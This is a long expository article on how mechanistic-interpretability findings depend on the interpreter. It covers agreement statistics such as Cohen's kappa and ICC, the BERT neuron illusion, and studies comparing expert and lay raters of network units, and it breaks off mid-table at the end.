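# How interpretability findings depend on who does the interpreting

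## What interpreters report, and how agreement between them is measured

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network learns, and they seldom know what those rules are. Interpretability research tries to recover them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one branch, mechanistic interpretability, as the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The findings are usually short claims, for example that one neuron responds to the word "blue", or that a certain group of components compares two years and favours the later one.

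The network does not come with such descriptions, so an interpreter has to supply them. The interpreter may be a person, a team, a language model or an AI agent. Two interpreters can examine the same network and describe it differently. Researchers can measure how often this happens, much as doctors have long measured how often two of them read the same scan alike. They can also measure how much of the difference comes from the interpreters and how much from the network. Both measurements require terms for the parts of a network and some statistics of agreement.

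### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. The model uses the final layer's list to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

A *neuron* is a single number that a layer computes. Suppose a neuron is high whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Barez and colleagues would then accept that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Few neurons match a single concept this clearly, and many respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader.

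An *attention head* is a model component that carries information from one token position to another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to continue the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". A well-known type of head, the induction head, attends from the second "Durs" to the "ley" that followed the first, and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

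Because one neuron may represent several concepts, researchers often look for combinations of neurons instead. A *feature* is a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, that an interpreter takes to stand for one property of the input or output. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that success with this direction does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal. A *feature label* is the short verbal description an interpreter gives a feature or neuron, such as "refusal" or "blue".

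Interpreters usually find features in bulk with a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activity from a few active features in a large dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The interpreter sets the weight of that penalty and the size of the dictionary, and both affect which features the SAE finds. For example, a single feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one.

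A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a larger number. Conmy and colleagues report that earlier researchers traced this to early components that respond to the "17" and later ones that boost every year above it.

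Interpreters often test such claims with probes or ablation. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the length of a sentence, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. If the model can no longer name the colour of the sky after its "blue" neuron is set to zero, it probably needed that neuron.

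*Activation patching* replaces one activation with its value from another input. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for people without a technical background, explain it with two sentences. The model first receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". It then receives "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". On a third run, it receives the Colosseum sentence again, but the interpreter overwrites one activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. The method cannot detect what the two sentences share. Sharkey and colleagues make this point about a similar pair, noting that a patch between two capitals cannot reveal how the model determines that the answer is a city. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and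 interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the names for the technique and its close relatives.

### From a trained network to a published finding

Conmy and colleagues set out the routine that most circuit studies follow. It begins when the interpreter notices a behaviour in the model, collects prompts that bring it out, and picks a metric for it. For the war sentences, the metric was the probability of years above 17 minus the probability of the rest. The interpreter chooses the prompts, the metric and the task itself. The choice of task depends on a human idea of what counts as a single task, and the network may not divide its work in the same way.

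Next the interpreter decides how finely to divide the network. The units may be whole layers and attention heads, single neurons, or these same parts treated separately at each token position. An interpreter who works at the level of heads cannot report findings about single neurons.

The interpreter then searches the network by replacing the signal along one connection after another and watching the metric. Some projects replace the signal with zeros, some with its average over the dataset, and some with its value from a contrasting prompt. The interpreter must also decide how small an effect to ignore. Conmy and colleagues automated this stage with an algorithm, ACDC, that starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it compares the predictions of the cut-down network with those of the full one, and it deletes the connection if the cut widens the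 gap by less than a threshold τ. On the war sentences, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This is encouraging, but the match is with other interpreters' conclusions, and a person chose the threshold.

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on two tiny networks that engineers had compiled from known programs, so they could check its output against the correct circuit. The algorithm did poorly when it replaced activations with values from contrasting inputs. With no other change, using zeros instead recovered the circuit perfectly at any positive threshold. Zeros are not always a safe choice, however, since they can push a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use.

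In the last stage, researchers say what each surviving part does. Sharkey and colleagues call this stage less formulaic than the others. Researchers rely on intuition to form a hypothesis, design an experiment to suit it, revise, and stop when they are satisfied. Papers usually present only the final description, so a reader cannot tell how many other descriptions the interpreter tried, or would have tried with different training.

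Interpreting a single feature takes fewer steps. The interpreter chooses a body of text, finds the passages where the feature is most active, and names what they have in common. Here too, the choice of text limits which names the interpreter might give the feature.

### Why two interpreters may differ

When two teams publish different accounts of one behaviour, part of the difference may come from what the people know and expect. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters who look for a common thread in a set of examples may project human concepts onto a model that is using unfamiliar ones. Expectations also affect what interpreters look at. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students read a language model's intermediate layers as if each were the last. One student, interested in gender stereotypes, wrote a prompt that pairs "king" with "queen"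 and "actor" with "actress" and ends on "pilot". An engineer might never have typed that prompt. The word "steward" ranked high in several middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student was not sure how to "use this to draw firm conclusions".

Interpreters' reports also differ because of the tools they use. A probe can find only the concepts for which somebody has prepared labelled data, whereas an SAE returns thousands of features that nobody specified in advance and leaves the interpreter to name them. If one person uses a probe and another uses an SAE on the same layer, they will write different reports even if they think alike.

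The settings used with a single tool can change the interpretation, as the tiny networks showed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found the same by directly comparing metrics and patching methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore proposes a checklist for auditors of patching studies, who would repeat part of the work with different metrics, replacement values, random seeds and prompts.

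Finally, chance affects what interpreters find. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the random seed changes, even with the same data and design. Frequent and clear features tend to reappear more reliably than rare ones. Chance also affects which passages end up in the sample an interpreter looks at.

Two teams usually differ in all of these at once, so comparing their papers cannot show which difference mattered. That requires varying one while holding the others fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) does this for feature labels that language models write and score. It varies in turn the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that explains and the wording of the explanation.

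### Reliability and validity

Agreement between interpreters does not show that they are correct. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) distinguishes reliability, which is measured by comparing raters with each other when no gold standard exists, from validity, which is measured by comparing a rater with a gold standard. Five people can have perfect reliability and still be wrong if they all label a feature "legal language" because every passage they saw came from a contract, when the feature actually responds to long sentences.

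Interpretability seldom has a gold standard, except in compiled networks, which are toy models. Reliability is easier to measure, and van der Ben and colleagues study only reliability, arguing that scores must be consistent before anyone can claim they are valid. Their argument is sound for labels that contradict each other, since at least one must be wrong, and frequent contradiction therefore limits how often interpreters can be right. Labels that merely differ are harder to judge, since "blue" and "colour words" might both be fair descriptions at different levels of detail.

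### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. However, raters sometimes agree by chance. If two people each randomly label 90 per cent of features interpretable, they will agree on 82 per cent of all features on average.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

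Suppose two raters, A and B, judge whether each of 100 features is interpretable. In one study they judge nearly all the features interpretable, and in another their judgments are more mixed.

| | Mostly interpretable | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 80 | 45 |
| Both say no | 5 | 40 |
| Only A says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only B says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.78 | 0.50 |
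| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In both studies the raters disagree on 15 of the 100 features, so observed agreement is 0.85. In the first study A says yes to 88 features and B to 87. Chance agreement is then 0.88 × 0.87 for the joint yeses plus 0.12 × 0.13 for the joint noes, which makes 0.781, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. In the second study A says yes to 53 and B to 52, so chance agreement falls to 0.501 and kappa rises to about 0.70.

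Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and Shankar and Bangdiwala, using very similar tables, obtained kappas of 0.32 and 0.70 from the same 85 per cent agreement. The effect also appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* re-examines a study in which two examiners judged the left eyes of 60 animals for fitness to breed. They agreed on 53, almost always on a yes, and kappa was 0.18. Dividing the same 53 agreements evenly between yes and no gave a kappa of 0.77.

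Shankar and Bangdiwala treat such results as a defect of kappa and recommend another coefficient, which gives 0.82 and 0.72 for their two tables. But a low kappa can also be informative. In the first study above, at least one rater rejected 20 features, but both raters rejected only 5 of them. A researcher who wants to know which features to discard learns very little from these two raters, even though they agreed on 85 per cent of features overall. Both kappa and percentage agreement are hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

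With more than two raters, *Fleiss' kappa* averages agreement over all pairs and computes chance agreement as if every rater said yes equally often. *Krippendorff's alpha* adds a correction for small samples and also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. An average can hide one rater who differs from the rest. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a teaching example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. A version of Cohen's kappa for several raters comes to 0.45. One of the five calls 12 traces abnormal, while the others call between 6 and 9, and leaving that person out raises kappa to 0.75. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67, which shows how imprecise the estimate can be with a handful of raters and a few dozen items.

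For scores on a scale the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

Variance within items is the spread of scores that the same item receives from different raters or under different conditions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions, and the choice matters when one rater is stricter than another. If one person scores three features 3, 4 and 5, and a second scores them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the features identically. The ICC is then 1 if it measures only consistency, but 0.33 if it measures whether the scores themselves match. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters.

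*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had people with different levels of expertise rate explanations on five-point scales and found very low intraclass correlations (ICCs). It attributes these to differences in calibration between the expertise levels rather than random disagreement. This has some support, since raters seldom differed by more than a point and every group rated coherence and specificity highest. But the study also reports how similarly raters ranked the qualities, on a scale from 0 (no concordance) to 1 (full concordance), and the two values are 0.26 and 0.08. Differences in strictness alone would not produce values that low.

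*Jaccard overlap* compares sets, such as two circuits or two lists of the best features. It is the number of members the sets share divided by the number that appear in either set. Two circuits of ten heads each that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The measure ignores whatever both interpreters left out, so it can fall when kappa rises. For the features that A and B accepted in the table, it is 0.84 in the first study and 0.75 in the second. It also doesn't correct for chance. Van der Ben and colleagues add a correction by dividing the overlap by what random selection would give.

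### Writing, rating and predicting

To make sense of any of these numbers, readers need to know what the raters had to do, because studies that describe people as "interpreting" a unit (a neuron, a head or a feature) may have given them any of three different tasks.

Researchers may have asked raters to write a label in their own words. This task is the closest to what researchers do in their own work, and the hardest to score. If one person writes "blue" and another writes "colours of the sky", somebody has to decide whether these count as the same answer before kappa can be calculated, because kappa requires categories. That decision is itself an interpretation, and a second judge may make it differently.

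Researchers may instead show interpreters a finished label and ask how well it fits. Kappa and the ICC apply directly to these ratings. Agreement is likely to be higher because everyone starts from the same words, but part of it may arise because the label influences what people see. Nearly everyone will accept a vague label such as "descriptive language". Agreement also depends heavily on the exact question. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two people judged the work of AI agents, and their kappa was 0.8 for the quality of the final description but 0.46 for whether a proposed experiment fully tested the hypothesis. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a similar drop when four raters coded papers on AI evaluation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for which agreement statistic a paper had used, which raters could read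 on the page, and 0.54 for whether the paper had used it properly.

In the remaining task, prediction, the rater reads a label, sees new passages, and says which of them will activate the unit. These answers are checked against the unit's actual activations, so the score measures correctness as well as consensus, and a vague label that everyone accepted will score badly. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing people who have the explanation with people who do not, since some predictions are easy without any help. Even a perfect score shows only that the interpreter knows what activates the unit. Learning how the unit affects the model's output requires ablating or patching it.

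## Two annotators and the changing meaning of a BERT neuron

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a language model's neurons changed when they fed the same model different text. The model was BERT, which many researchers used at the time to turn sentences into lists of numbers. BERT reads each sentence with a special marker in front, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker, which serve as a summary of the sentence. The team treated each of these numbers as a neuron.

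Neuron 221 looked easy to label at first. The team ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT and read the ones that gave this neuron its highest values. These questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" seemed a fair label. When the team then tried passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and Everton football club discussing a new stadium on 16 June 2006. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each collection suggested a clear label, but the three labels were unrelated.

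### The annotation experiment

To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and the novels. They picked neurons at random and, for each neuron, took the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most. For comparison, they did the same with random directions, which combine all 768 numbers using random weights. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random.

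Two annotators from a pool of six examined each set and recorded any pattern they saw. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Split | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
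| Top for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 0.70 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | −0.10 |
| Random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 0.14 |

The ten sentences that most activated a neuron clearly had more in common than random sentences. But the top ten for random directions had as much in common as the top ten for neurons, and there is no reason to expect a random mixture of 768 numbers to represent one concept. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

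The random sets show how readily people find patterns. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 4 of the 29 sets, but in another 11, one annotator saw a pattern and the other didn't. An annotator working alone would on average have reported a pattern in about a third of the sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report agreement only as percentages; the kappa values are calculated from the paper's counts. They say that annotators agreed more about top-activating sentences than about random sentences. Kappa supports this for neurons but not for random directions, where the annotators never both answered no, so kappa falls just below zero despite 82 per cent agreement.

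The team also counted the different patterns that annotators recorded for each neuron across the four collections, merging descriptions that meant the same thing. The average was 2.5 patterns per neuron.

### Why the meaning changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow and unusual range of English. A simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's 768 numbers which collection a sentence came from. The Quora questions and the novels occupy different regions of the space these numbers define, so the most extreme sentences from one need not resemble those from the other. Their activation values often differed too. When the team compared collections two at a time, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases.

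This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The team's explanation for that is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence about population statistics happens to score high on a neuron, its neighbours tend to score high too. The top ten sentences may then mostly be about population statistics, even if the neuron has no general connection with the subject.

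The team distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- If mathematics is a *global* concept, there is a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common from any starting point.
- If it is a *dataset-level* concept, such a direction exists, but it works only in the region that one collection occupies.
- If it is a *local* concept, mathematical sentences form a cluster, and no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

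BERT does seem to have some global directions. The team sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, against 1.7 per cent by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, where chance would give almost none. However, the tokens that changed steadily for the most neurons were words like "can", "is" and "that", which have little to do with the topics the annotators had named.

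The evidence for local clusters is weaker. The team compared the top ten sentences' similarity to each other with their similarity to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had seen a pattern (0.026) than when they had not (0.010). This difference was statistically significant across all collections combined, but not in either of the two Wikipedia collections alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise "primarily" from local geometry, but overlaps this small cannot establish that.

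The remaining cause is annotator error. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another 40 patterns in 25. The annotators did not all see the same sets of sentences, which may explain some of this gap. But a nearly threefold difference in rate suggests that some people see more patterns than others.

A second annotator protects only against one person imagining a pattern, since the other may not see it. Both people read the same ten sentences, which are affected by the peculiarities of Quora and the clustering of similar sentences, so two careful annotators could independently write "song titles" for neuron 221 and both be wrong.

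How wrong the label "song titles" would be depends on what the neuron does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which describes a different "illusion" that arises in activation patching, takes the BERT result as a sign that single neurons respond to several concepts. If so, the label is incomplete rather than false, but it would still mislead anyone who used it to predict the neuron's behaviour on text from a novel.

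### Limits of the BERT study

The samples are small, but the main contrast between neurons (80 per cent) and random sentences (14 per cent) still holds. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 61 to 91 per cent for neurons and about 6 to 31 per cent for random sentences.

The average of 2.5 patterns per neuron is less certain. The paper refers to 25 annotated neurons, but that number is the sum of its counts for the four collections (5, 8, 6 and 6), so it evidently counts sets of sentences rather than neurons that annotators followed through all four collections. The average must then rest on fewer neurons, or on annotations outside the table. The study also doesn't compare annotations of two different samples from the same collection, so some of the variety might come from drawing new sentences rather than from changing the source.

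The annotators belonged to the research team and knew which collection they were reading. Someone who knows the sentences come from novels may be quicker to write "flirtation", one of the recorded patterns, than someone who does not.

The choice of network matters too. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for layers whose design gives each number a special role, for example by applying a non-linear function to each number separately. The lists that a model passes from layer to layer lack this property, and BERT's sentence summary is one of them, so it is unsurprising that its 768 "neurons" did no better than random directions. Neurons elsewhere in a network might do better, although Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believed that the illusion occurred there as well. They did not test other models, or activations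 for individual words.

### Blinding and wider samples

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, compared two language model designs. Evaluators from the team spent one or two minutes on each of 660 neurons, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. At most model sizes, the new design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent. One evaluator marked only about 20 per cent of the neurons in the standard design interpretable, while the other two marked about 40 per cent. After removing the blinding, the team concluded that this evaluator was stricter and less willing to ignore weak activations.

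Blinding stopped the evaluators from favouring their own design, but their evidence was still narrow because they read mainly top-activating text. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying that this had made them more pessimistic about the measure.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) sampled the whole range of activation. They divided each unit's range into 11 equal intervals, and a blinded annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and SAE features. The median score was 0 for neuron intervals and 12 for feature intervals, and the team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. A feature's top examples can hide how it behaves at lower activations. For one feature, 98 per cent of the tokens were in Arabic script when it was strongly active, but only 25 per cent were when it was barely active. The study had only one annotator, who was also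 one of the paper's authors, so it cannot show whether a second person would have given similar scores.

Top examples remain popular because they work well for writing labels. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes a well-known method for labelling neurons with a language model. The method ran 50,000 texts through the network and gave the explainer the top 20, which worked better than random ones. Some recent studies write the label from top examples but test it on wider evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests each label on ten passages where the neuron is active and ten where it is silent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses wider evidence to write the label. It gives its explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, then tests the label on passages from different articles.

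The passages in which a feature is inactive also matter. The research group EleutherAI points out that choosing them at random gives a weak test of whether a label is too broad. If a feature responds only to "stop" after "don't", the label "stop" will pass easily, because few random passages contain "stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

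None of this helps much if all the text comes from one source. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to avoid the BERT illusion by using The Pile, a collection of code, books, academic writing and other text. They also chose neurons that each promote one particular next word, expecting these to behave more consistently. Each of their 50 sets of top prompts drew on at least two parts of The Pile. They concede that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

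Checking a label on a second collection is a more direct test. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for only one feature, which was active when a model was about to produce a made-up number or date. The label held on 10,000 samples from a very different collection. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested labels on sentences with the same meaning in English and Serbian. Features labeled by meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as across rewordings in English. They also missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were identical, and the labels gave no indication of this.

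### Random controls

Random directions in BERT were an early version of a control that researchers now apply to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. This suggests that their original features reflected something the model had learned and not just regularities in the text.

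*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common automated scores sometimes failed to tell a trained model from a randomised one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. As in BERT, units can look interpretable even when training has done little to determine their directions. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the rest of each SAE was still trained, and that in another study SAEs with random feature directions were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling a model's behaviour.

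Controls can also test the task that human raters perform. In one common task, people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images will activate it more. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can sometimes succeed by grouping similar images, without being able to say what the unit responds to. Its control replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measures only understanding of the unit, people should then be right half the time.

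## Experts and laypeople judging the same network units

Most of the people who judged neurons and features in the studies so far were researchers, and several were judging their own team's work. Laypeople might see different things in the same examples. Training could make people better at working out what a unit responds to, give them more precise words for it, or just make them stricter judges. Each effect would appear in a different task, so a finding about expertise in one task need not hold in another.

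### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Image classifiers are convenient for comparing experts with laypeople, because anyone can look at a photograph. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used Inception V1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each unit was a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in an image. The team averaged each grid to get a single activation.

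Participants did the task described at the end of the last section. After seeing reference images for a unit, they chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They also said how confident they were and then saw the right answer.

Some of the reference images were ordinary photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline. Others were synthetic images, which a computer makes by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Researchers often publish such synthetic images to illustrate what a unit detects.

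The photographs were more useful than the synthetic images. In a first experiment with ten people, accuracy was 92 per cent with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without reference images, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people, compared experts with laypeople. The experts had worked with synthetic images of this kind or at least knew about convolutional networks, the family that includes Inception V1. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

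This result does not show that experts and laypeople are equally good at the task, because an experiment with 23 people could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The definition of an expert was also broad. The task was easy by design, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation, and laypeople were already right most of the time, which left experts little room to do better.

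Still, accuracy depended more on which images participants saw than on who the participants were. When they saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73 per cent with a photograph and 65 per cent with a synthetic image. Participants did slightly better on units that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. In this small sample, researchers' opinions about which units were interpretable barely predicted which ones other people could understand.

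### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show dogs' faces, so someone who believes the unit detects faces will usually choose the right photograph in the task above. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

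The team recruited 323 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The main results come from 250 of them, 50 in each of five conditions. Four conditions offered different kinds of reference images and the fifth offered none. The instructions said only that a machine "favoured" certain images, without mentioning units or activations.

The two experts were the study's first authors. Each answered all 180 questions in all five conditions, and the team intended their scores as an upper limit on human performance.

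Crowd workers were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images, perhaps because they assumed that the main object in a photograph matters most. Every kind of reference image raised this to between 66 and 68 per cent. The experts had designed the task and knew how the patches were placed, but they scored in the same range as the crowd workers.

Two people are too few to represent experts in general. But these two had every advantage and still got ordinary scores, which suggests that the reference images limited performance. Nine pictures of dogs may not contain enough information to show whether a unit responds to the eye or the face, even to someone who knows a lot about networks.

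### Naming what a unit responds to

In both of those experiments, participants only had to choose between two images. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five annotators to use their own words. The researchers studied a network that identifies birds. For each of 12 species, they trained a small extra network to reproduce the original network's score from five features instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they kept the features that supplied most of the evidence for the species and highlighted the part of the picture responsible for each feature.

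This produced about 1,500 highlighted pictures. Annotators sorted each species' pictures into groups and gave the groups names such as "eye" or "open wing". They could leave a picture unnamed if the highlighting made no sense to them. The team then compared every pair of annotators.

| What the team compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Which pictures to name at all (Jaccard overlap) | 0.79 |
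| Groups, each matched with one of the other person's | 0.78 |
| Groups, where one may match several | 0.91 |
| Same name for groups matched one to one | 0.57 |
| Same name for groups where one may match several | 0.53 |

The annotators agreed much more about which pictures belonged together than about what to call them. The team counted synonyms such as "beak" and "nose" as the same name, and much of the remaining disagreement was about the level of detail. When the team also accepted pairs in which one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "open wing", agreement on names rose to about 0.97.

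None of these figures corrects for chance. If two people each sort a species' pictures into three or four groups, many pictures will match by luck. The annotators' groups also matched the network's features only loosely. On average, about two thirds of the pictures in a group came from a single feature, and only about half of a feature's pictures fell into a single group. So five people could agree fairly well on bird parts that did not line up with the units they were meant to describe.

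Annotators in the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues often left a picture unnamed because the highlighting fell on the background or the edge of the image. The team points out that such pictures may indicate that the classifier relies on the wrong evidence. An engineer might recognise this problem where someone else would see only noise, but the study did not compare experts with laypeople.

### Experts rating finished explanations

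Agreement was higher when two researchers judged explanations they had not written. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains SAE features in a language model. Each explanation covers the text that activates a feature, the words that become more likely when researchers amplify the feature, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature in the paper is active on words about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

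Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the explanations of 40 features, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. They scored the plausibility of the connection from 1 to 5, and the team counted 4 or above as a pass. The raters agreed on whether an explanation passed for 37 of the 40 features (92.5 per cent), and Cohen's kappa was 0.83. The team had chosen features with low, middling and high scores, so passes and failures were well mixed. Based on the published figures, chance agreement was only about 57 per cent, which kept kappa high.

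The same raters agreed less when they classified how each feature's input and output meanings were related. The choices were equivalent, different but related, or no coherent connection. The raters chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features, and kappa was 0.58.

This lower figure matters for one of the paper's main findings. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7 per cent of the features with reliable explanations at both ends have different input and output meanings. A language model made that classification, using the same three labels on which two experienced people disagreed in three cases out of ten. The finding would still hold if the raters mostly disagreed about whether two different meanings were related, but if they often disagreed about whether the meanings were different, the percentage would depend heavily on who did the labelling.

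The study had no lay raters. The high agreement on passes may reflect the raters' shared training or just a clear question.

### Errors by crowd workers, and how to pool their answers

Crowd workers made many more errors in a simpler rating task. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked each worker to select which of 15 photographs matched a neuron's explanation, which might be a single word like "lizard". The team calculated how closely these answers followed the neuron's activation across its whole range.

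To measure the workers' errors, the team ran a test on ten neurons using photographs that already had labels. Nine workers judged each photograph, and about 23 per cent of individual answers were wrong. Some of these errors may have been due to the labels, which are sometimes wrong or ambiguous.

An error rate of this size matters most when a concept is rare, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Suppose 10 photographs in 1,000 show a lizard. A worker who is wrong 23 per cent of the time will find about 8 of the 10 but will also select about 228 photographs without a lizard, so an accurate explanation of a lizard neuron would seem to fit badly.

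Researchers usually deal with this by averaging several workers' answers or taking a majority vote. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule instead, to estimate the probability that the concept is really present:

P(present | votes) = L₁β / (L₁β + L₀(1 − β))

Here L₁ is the probability of getting these votes if the concept is present, L₀ is their probability if it is absent, and β is the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes. With three workers, an error rate of 23 per cent and the team's value of 0.05 for β, the methods give these results:

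| Workers who say yes | Average | Majority vote | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | absent | 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | absent | 0.02 |
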